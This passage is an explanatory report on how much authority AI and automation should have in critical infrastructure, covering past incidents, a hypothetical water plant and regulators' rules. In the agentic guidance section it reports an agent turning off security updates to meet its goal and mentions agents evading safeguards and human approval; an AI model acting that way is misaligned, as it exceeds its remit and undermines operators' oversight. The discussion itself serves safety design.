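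Relying more on an automated aid under time pressure can improve people's performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, people followed the aid more and did at least as well as it would have. By contrast, in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who were short of time used AI advice less appropriately and were slightly less accurate.

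Much of this probably happens because hurried people move closer to whatever the machine recommends, so the result depends on how good the recommendation is. The dosing model might deserve the extra trust on an ordinary day, but it probably deserves less during an incident unlike anything in its training data, when the operator also has less time to check it. Participants in these experiments weren't running a plant or in any danger, so the results can't show how large the effect would be in a control room.

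### Incidents that overwhelmed their operators

An incident that unfolds over hours can still leave people almost no time for each decision. On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disrupted several units. About five hours later, 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a valve was shut but the control system showed it as open, so operators kept pumping liquid into a vessel that couldn't drain. Their screens gave no overview of the process, and they received too many alarms to respond effectively. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

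Five hours would have been plenty of time to shut the unit down. HSE also criticises the attempts to keep it running. Adding an AI system with its own warnings could make alarm overload worse unless engineers remove or combine other alarms. An AI could help by grouping alarms that have the same cause, but during an unfamiliar fault it might put the important one in the wrong group. Operators would still need to see the few readings they use to decide whether to shut down.

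Designers may also assume that people will respond faster than they do. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that if the software did this by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

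The same faulty readings also triggered other cockpit warnings, which Boeing had not reproduced when it tested how pilots would respond. The water company could make the same mistake if it timed an operator's response to one chlorine alarm with nothing else going wrong. A fairer test would include the pump alarm, the pressure alarm and the phone calls from residents that would come at the same time.

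Some incidents happen too fast for any operator to handle. On 28 April 2025, the voltage on Spain's power grid rose until generators began to disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher. The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation. An operator might have had time to read an alarm, but not to diagnose the problem and coordinate a response.

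The grid's automatic defences didn't prevent the collapse either. They disconnected customers to balance supply and demand, but that can raise the voltage, which was already too high. People could have helped earlier by ensuring that enough power stations were ready to control the voltage. In the half-hour before the collapse, operators responded to unusual swings in the grid, and some of their corrections raised the voltage. A faster controller, whether AI or not, would have needed both the right response and equipment able to carry it out.

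### Cyberattacks on plants

When attackers break into an office network, the usual response is to disconnect the affected computers, which limits the damage and is easy to reverse. In a plant, the same action can stop a physical process. In May 2021, ransomware infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and kept it shut for five days, and filling stations in several states ran out of petrol. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls.

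If an attack begins while staff are asleep, a security agent could respond faster than they could. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for planned NIST guidance, lists autonomous response to cyber incidents as one possible use of AI agents, with guardrails that engineers have tested and verified. The guardrails would have to cover the physical effects of the agent's actions as well as the effects on computers.

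Suppose the water plant's dosing model runs on the vendor's computers. At three in the morning, a security agent detects an unknown login and cuts the plant's outside connection, so the chlorine pump receives no new instructions. Depending on how engineers set it up, the pump may stop, keep its last setting or switch to the fixed dose. If it stops while water is still flowing, the agent has caused the harm it was supposed to prevent. An attacker who knew about the agent could stop the plant by staging a suspicious login.

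Waiting for a person is also dangerous, because an attacker who controls the pump can change the dose in seconds. The company can make waiting safer by keeping the outlet valve and its sensor off the network, so an attacker can't disable them remotely. It could then let the agent block remote logins and suspicious accounts on its own, but require approval before it cuts any connection the dosing equipment needs. Engineers can identify those connections by unplugging each one during a planned test.

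### Deciding in advance

The company can avoid much of the time pressure by making some decisions before an incident begins. To authorise an action in advance, it needs to define a trigger that an instrument can detect, a definite response and a rule for ending that response. The table gives examples for the water plant.

| Trigger | Action authorised in advance | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The analyser fails | The fixed dose replaces the model's dose | When a technician has checked the analyser |
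| Chlorine alarm while the tank is empty | The plant halves its flow to the town | After 30 minutes, unless the operator extends it |
| Chlorine beyond the extreme limit | The outlet valve closes | When a hand test shows that the water is safe |
| Unknown remote login | The security agent blocks remote access | When security staff have reviewed the login |

People still make these decisions, but in advance, when they have time to consult engineers and test the result. The weakness is that someone has to foresee the situation. The Iberian grid's defences followed a plan that suited a different kind of failure. The water plant's fixed dose could also be badly wrong during a storm. The company should therefore rehearse each action under several faults, including some where the planned response makes things worse.

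Moving automatically to a safe state is often the best action to authorise because it needs the least diagnosis. An operator who sees the chlorine falling doesn't have to know why before closing the outlet. At Milford Haven, an automatic shutdown when the vessel was too full could have worked without anyone discovering that the valve was shut, provided the shutdown's sensor was working. But shutdowns cost money, so managers have a reason to set the triggers too loosely. Stopping can also be unsafe, since a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind.

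For each action that people still have to choose, engineers can calculate the latest useful moment to start it. Mussi and colleagues call this the Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the time the action takes to work. For example, an overloaded power line heats up until automatic equipment disconnects it. If that will happen in 20 minutes and a power station needs 15 minutes to change its output, the operator has five minutes to decide whether to use the power station. A battery that responds in seconds leaves almost the full 20 minutes. A display would be safer if it showed the time left to decide on each option, because an operator who saw only the 20 minutes could wait too long to use the power station.

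### Buying time

Slowing the process can help people more than speeding up their response. When the chlorine alarm sounds and the tank is empty, the untreated water is ten minutes from the first homes. If the plant automatically halves the flow, the water takes 20 minutes to get there. The operator still needs ten minutes, which leaves ten to spare. Under SPAR-H's rules, the time is no longer "barely adequate", and the estimated chance of a wrong diagnosis falls from 50 to 5 per cent, even under extreme stress.

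The company would have to check how far it can safely reduce the flow, because low pressure can let dirty water into the pipes through cracks. Similarly, a self-driving car can slow down when its sensors become less reliable, and a grid operator can keep some lines lightly loaded so they can carry more power when another line fails. Each measure makes daily operation less efficient, so companies may be tempted to drop it after a few years without an incident.

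Better prediction also gives operators more time to respond. If an AI system warns of an alarm five to ten minutes ahead, as Honeywell reports from several pilot projects, the operator at the water plant would have up to twice as long. Predicting alarms is much less risky than letting the AI act, because the ordinary alarm still sounds if the prediction fails. But operators shouldn't come to depend on the early warning, and too many false ones would add to the flood of alarms.

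### Who prevails when people and machines disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft were on course to collide near Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller working alone at two screens told the airliner to descend. Seconds later, the automatic collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft issued instructions for the airliner to climb and the cargo aircraft to descend. The airliner's crew followed the controller's instruction and the cargo crew followed their system's, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board died.

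The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller, or if both had followed the automatic systems. The rules at the time were not clear enough about which took priority. Under international rules, pilots must now follow the automatic system even if a controller says the opposite. This makes sense because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, and the controller couldn't see those instructions.

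The 737 MAX shows why the machine should not always prevail over the human. Its software relied on one faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The pilots needed to override the software quickly, but most had never been told it existed. No general rule about which side prevails would have been right both at Überlingen and on the 737 MAX. The company has to decide separately for each function, based on which side has better information and how thoroughly engineers have tested the machine.

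At the water plant, the operator's decision should override the dosing model's, because the model depends on a few sensors and the operator can always choose a simpler fallback. The outlet valve should override both, because it has its own sensor and a single, well-tested job. But a false reading could close the valve while firefighters need water. The company should name someone who can reopen it after testing the water by hand, and staff should practise the procedure in advance.

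### Should an operator widen an AI's authority in mid-incident?

Suppose a storm washes organic matter into the river while the tank is empty. The chlorine level is falling, and the model outputs a request, with 99 per cent confidence, to raise the dose from 1.5 to 2.25 milligrams per litre at once. Its limits allow a change of only 0.02 milligrams per litre every five minutes, but the operator has the password to lift them.

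There is a serious case for lifting the rate limit. Engineers set it with ordinary days in mind, and under it the change would take more than three hours. The model may be right, and the operator may be alone and overloaded. If the operator misdiagnoses the problem half the time, the act-or-ask rule lets the model act at only about 50 per cent confidence. Refusing to lift the limit is also a decision, and people could fall ill because of it.

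The argument against is that the confidence score adds little when it is needed most. The small self-driving car's confidence, for example, hardly changed when researchers spoiled its camera images, although its predictions got much worse. Suppose that in incidents like this one the model's large corrections are right half the time. It reports 99 per cent confidence for 90 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. After seeing that score, the chance that the correction is right is

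(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The model's reported confidence of 99 per cent has raised the operator's estimate only from 50 to 60 per cent. If a stuck sensor or an attacker produced the readings, the model could report the same confidence and be wrong.

The operator is also in a poor position to judge the request. The experiments with time pressure suggest that a hurried person may accept advice they would reject if they had more time. Lifting the limit goes further than accepting one piece of advice, because it lets the model take later actions that the operator hasn't seen. The operator usually has options besides choosing between their own diagnosis and the model's. Closing the outlet, for example, would protect the town from this water whether the cause was the storm or a sensor.

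Sheh and Stanley describe AI systems that gracefully reduce their own performance in adverse conditions and alert their supervisors. Widening a system's authority during an incident does the reverse, since it gains power as conditions move away from those in which engineers tested it.

The case against loosening the rate limit seems stronger when the only new evidence is the model's confidence. The operator's better arguments, that the limit is wrong for storms and that people are overloaded, are reasons to prepare a storm mode in advance. Engineers could test larger dose changes in a simulator and against records of past storms. The mode might allow steps of 0.25 milligrams, but only when a separate meter confirms that the water is cloudy and a second chlorine sensor agrees with the first. It could switch off automatically after an hour. The operator would then choose between two tested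 sets of limits, using evidence that doesn't come from the model.

If nobody has prepared such a mode, the operator can still do a quick hand test of the water, then enter a single dose that the model recommends and leave the limits in place. The operator then has only one action to decide on, and can reverse it at the next reading. In rare incidents, every tested option may have failed and doing nothing would certainly cause harm. An untested action may then be the best one left, even if the model proposed it. The operator should be free to take it, but should know that the lack of a better option justifies it, not the 99 per cent on the screen.

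## What do safety authorities currently allow?

Government agencies in different industries take widely different positions on how much authority AI should have. California licenses cars with nobody at the wheel, while cybersecurity agencies advise plants and utilities to keep a person involved when AI controls equipment. Aviation authorities are writing rules for AI that works under human supervision. In nuclear power, engineers don't expect fully autonomous control soon.

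### Plants and utilities

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published the guidance most relevant to the water company. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, mainly because these models can invent plausible but false answers. If an operator asked a model whether it was safe to reopen the outlet valve, the model might cite a hand test that nobody had done.

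The agencies are less strict about other kinds of AI. They advise operators to limit, rather than ban, AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because AI may respond too slowly for some control loops and problems can escalate before staff notice them. Where AI changes how equipment is controlled, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can step in. The dosing model fits these recommendations fairly well, since it has a rate limit, a separate analyser and an operator who can switch it off.

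The agencies also want operators to keep conventional automation or manual control ready to take over from the AI, and to set thresholds for when it should. They don't suggest numbers for these thresholds. The water plant already switches to the fixed dose at a set analyser reading. The company could add a threshold for a slower decline in the model's accuracy. For example, the model might go back to advising if fewer than 90 per cent of its high-confidence doses were right in any week.

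The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back in. This works for a model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance. But a model that sets the dose can't have the same protection from attackers, because it has to send commands into the plant every five minutes.

### Agents

In May 2026, six of the same agencies, led by Australia's cybersecurity centre (ASD's ACSC), published separate guidance on AI agents, mainly those built on language models. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It mainly covers office computers and refers readers to the 2025 guidance for industrial equipment. Together, the two documents give little support for letting a language-model agent run a chlorine pump.

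The agencies worry that an agent may achieve its goal in a way nobody intended. In one example, an agent told to keep a computer system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts. They also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

The agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which tasks are low-risk. They want a person to approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse. They also want mechanisms that stop an agent from drifting out of low-risk work into more dangerous work. At the water plant, an agent could read the maintenance log on its own, but it would need approval before moving a valve to bring the standby filter into service.

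ASD's ACSC expects these limits to loosen in stages, with agents gaining access and independence as evidence accumulates. Until standards and testing methods mature, it advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

Both documents are voluntary, so a water company could legally ignore them, but after an accident a court or regulator might ask why it did.

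### NIST's planned profile

NIST is more encouraging about AI in critical infrastructure. Its April 2026 concept note by Sheh and Stanley lists systems that operators may use, including autonomous robots, autonomous vehicles and agents that respond to cyberattacks, and pairs each use with safeguards. The safeguards for robots resemble runtime assurance. They would include several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems and a deterministic fail-safe controller, which always responds to the same inputs in the same way.

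Another example is a plant-monitoring system that checks whether conditions are still within the range in which engineers verified it. Such a check would address some of the problems with confidence scores during a thaw or a sensor fault, if it used information the model didn't already have.

NIST's *Concept Note* announces a future profile, a guide to applying NIST's general AI risk framework in these industries. When the note's web page was last updated, on 7 April 2026, NIST was still inviting people to help develop the profile. NIST wants the finished document to give operators more confidence to deploy AI agents and tools. It differs from the cybersecurity agencies partly because it is describing what well-protected systems might do, while they are advising companies on what to install now.

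### Licensed driverless cars

Some authorities allow road vehicles much more autonomy, issuing permits for AI to drive with no person on board. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out a process in which a company tests its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. The company must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and submit a structured safety case covering its hardware, software and operations.

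According to a California State Assembly document, 36 companies hold permits for the first step, testing autonomous vehicles with a driver, but only six have received permits to test without one.

The mileage requirement can reveal only serious problems. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out a rate above about one in 17,000 miles, by the rule of three. Waymo estimates that average human drivers on the streets it serves have an injury crash about once in 266,000 miles. A car could therefore be many times more dangerous than a human driver and still complete the test miles without hurting anyone. The licensing decision depends much more on the safety case and on the department's ability to tighten the conditions later.

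The April 2026 rules strengthened that ability by letting the department limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. This limit on the cars' authority is useful but weaker than an independent device such as the water plant's outlet valve, because it works only if the company's own systems carry out the order.

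The same rules opened California's roads to heavy driverless trucks. The Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the truck-testing rules repealed, arguing that the state didn't properly study the danger of vehicles up to 16 times heavier than a robotaxi. The department says the rules followed extensive public comment and review. The union isn't neutral, because its members could lose work to driverless trucks, but a truck's weight does increase the harm a single mistake can do.

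### California's freeway ban

Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars had been driving into construction zones. It issued a recall, updated the software and resumed the rides by the end of July, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

The problem came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

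On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction covers commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

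Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents and called them largely isolated. But 11 harmless incidents are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. If the incidents were independent, the record would be consistent with a chance of injury as high as 24 per cent in each. The department was also responding to repeated incidents, since Waymo's earlier fixes hadn't stopped its cars from entering work zones.

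Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including those outside California. It kept its service on ordinary streets and continued to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, in effect returning to the first step of the licensing process for freeways.

Within days, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had fixed with new software before it filed the notice. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that at the end of November, Waymo still had no permanent fix for that problem and was keeping the cars off freeways. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to hazards such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has given no date for lifting the ban.

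### Aviation

Aviation authorities start from their existing safety targets and ask whether anyone can show that a trained model meets them. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, holds that introducing AI must not lower the level of safety people expect. It wants additional evidence and controls wherever AI could affect safety.

EASA divides AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist people, for example by giving a pilot information. Level 2 systems work in a team with people and can make some decisions automatically under human oversight. In 2025 the agency proposed detailed rules on trustworthy AI for these two levels, and planned a second proposal to apply them to particular parts of aviation. Its published timeline put airliners without pilots much later, at around 2050, according to *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering,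 2024).

The proposed framework also initially limits how critical an AI system's job may be. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the framework does not allow systems that keep learning while in service to do safety-related work. Each change from that learning would weaken the evidence from the system's earlier operating record, as a software update does.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Its 2024 roadmap recommends introducing AI gradually and learning from experience with low-risk uses. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, engineers "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance" for such systems. That approach assumes a designer can explain every part of the design, which nobody can do for a large neural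 network.

Researchers haven't yet agreed on a replacement. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes great potential in autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, but continuing uncertainty about how to certify these uses with confidence. Until engineers resolve that uncertainty, a pilot's supervision provides some of the assurance that a certificate otherwise would.

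### Nuclear power

In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) at the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald describe similar caution in nuclear power. They exclude fully autonomous operation from their analysis, but expect AI to gain more responsibility, either by sharing control with an operator or by running a process while an operator supervises.

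British law requires a nuclear company to reduce each risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth, and to show with evidence that it has done so. The remaining risk must also be tolerable, which companies normally show by comparing a calculated risk with numerical targets from the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation. A company whose AI controller had an excellent average record could still fail to meet the duty to reduce risk if it had left out a practical safeguard.

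Mascherona and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to more automation is the handover of control between machine and person. In 2010, staff at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in the US didn't properly complete a switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod, and the reactor's power rose too high within about 40 seconds. No AI was involved, but an AI controller that relied on a person as its backup would need the same kind of handover.

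The paper lists several ways a handover can fail. The machine may signal for help too late, the person may take over without understanding the state of the plant, or the machine may not detect that the person has collapsed. Under this approach, a company that wanted more autonomy for its AI would have to show that handovers were safe in both directions and that the AI usually made good decisions.

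### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so it would permit a dosing model that acts alone while an operator watches.

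The Act's high-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system that controlled the water plant's outlet valve would clearly qualify. The dosing model is a harder case because it does ordinary control, but the Act's definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure would endanger people's health.

These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, including those in water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. For aircraft, EASA's 2025 proposal is partly intended to turn the Act's requirements into aviation rules.

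### Functional-safety standards for AI

Operators have few technical standards to choose from. The three AI standards that CISA and its partners recommend all concern cybersecurity. They could help keep an attacker out of the dosing model, but they don't show how often the model will set a dangerous dose.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It divides AI into three classes: AI that engineers can assess under existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods exist yet. It also takes into account how the AI is used, because a model that performs a safety function needs much stronger evidence than one that can't interfere with such a function. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO published a more specific document for road vehicles,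 ISO/PAS 8800, the same year.

The easiest way for a plant to satisfy these documents is to keep the trained model out of the safety function and use a device such as the outlet valve for that function.

### Do strict rules prevent safer systems?

A rule that keeps people in control can cause harm if they make more mistakes than the machine. Waymo's analysis implies that its cars had about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than average human drivers would have had. A general ban on driverless cars would lose that benefit wherever human drivers replaced them. Similarly, requiring the water plant's operators to set every dose would lead to more bad doses if they were less accurate than the model.

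Waymo's safety record is a strong argument against a general ban but a weaker one against California's order, because it comes mostly from ordinary streets, which the order leaves open. On freeways, the people most at risk may be construction workers, who don't benefit from a passenger's quicker ride. Their risk could increase even if the overall crash rate fell.

The argument applies more strongly to the advice for plants. A company that read the 2025 guidance strictly might never have tried an AI controller like the one at the Yokkaichi chemical plant. But the guidance allows a company to argue that its limits and fallback make active control acceptable, and the companies behind that trial had prepared both.

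### Do the rules rely too much on supervision?

The opposite criticism is that requiring human oversight can make a system look safe without making it safer. CISA and its partners warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skill to operate equipment by hand and may miss whatever the AI misses. EASA notes that operators can trust a system too much or too little. All of these authorities still count on people to catch at least some of the AI's mistakes.

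Experiments on people and AI working together give good reason to doubt that human approval is a reliable safeguard, since human decision-makers tended to make the results worse when the AI was better than they were. Neither set of cybersecurity guidance sets a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. ASD's ACSC comes closest, advising regular tests of whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including human approval. A water company could meet a requirement for human approval with an operator who approves 288 actions a day without checking them.

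None of these authorities relies on human supervision alone. The cybersecurity agencies also ask for fallback controls, NIST for fail-safe controllers and California for a safety case. Removing the requirement for human supervision before engineers have a better replacement could leave a plant with no protection against hazards that nobody listed. It would be more useful to require evidence that supervision works. For example, a regulator could ask the water company what share of planted errors its operators catch, and refuse to count their approval as a safeguard if the company had never measured this.
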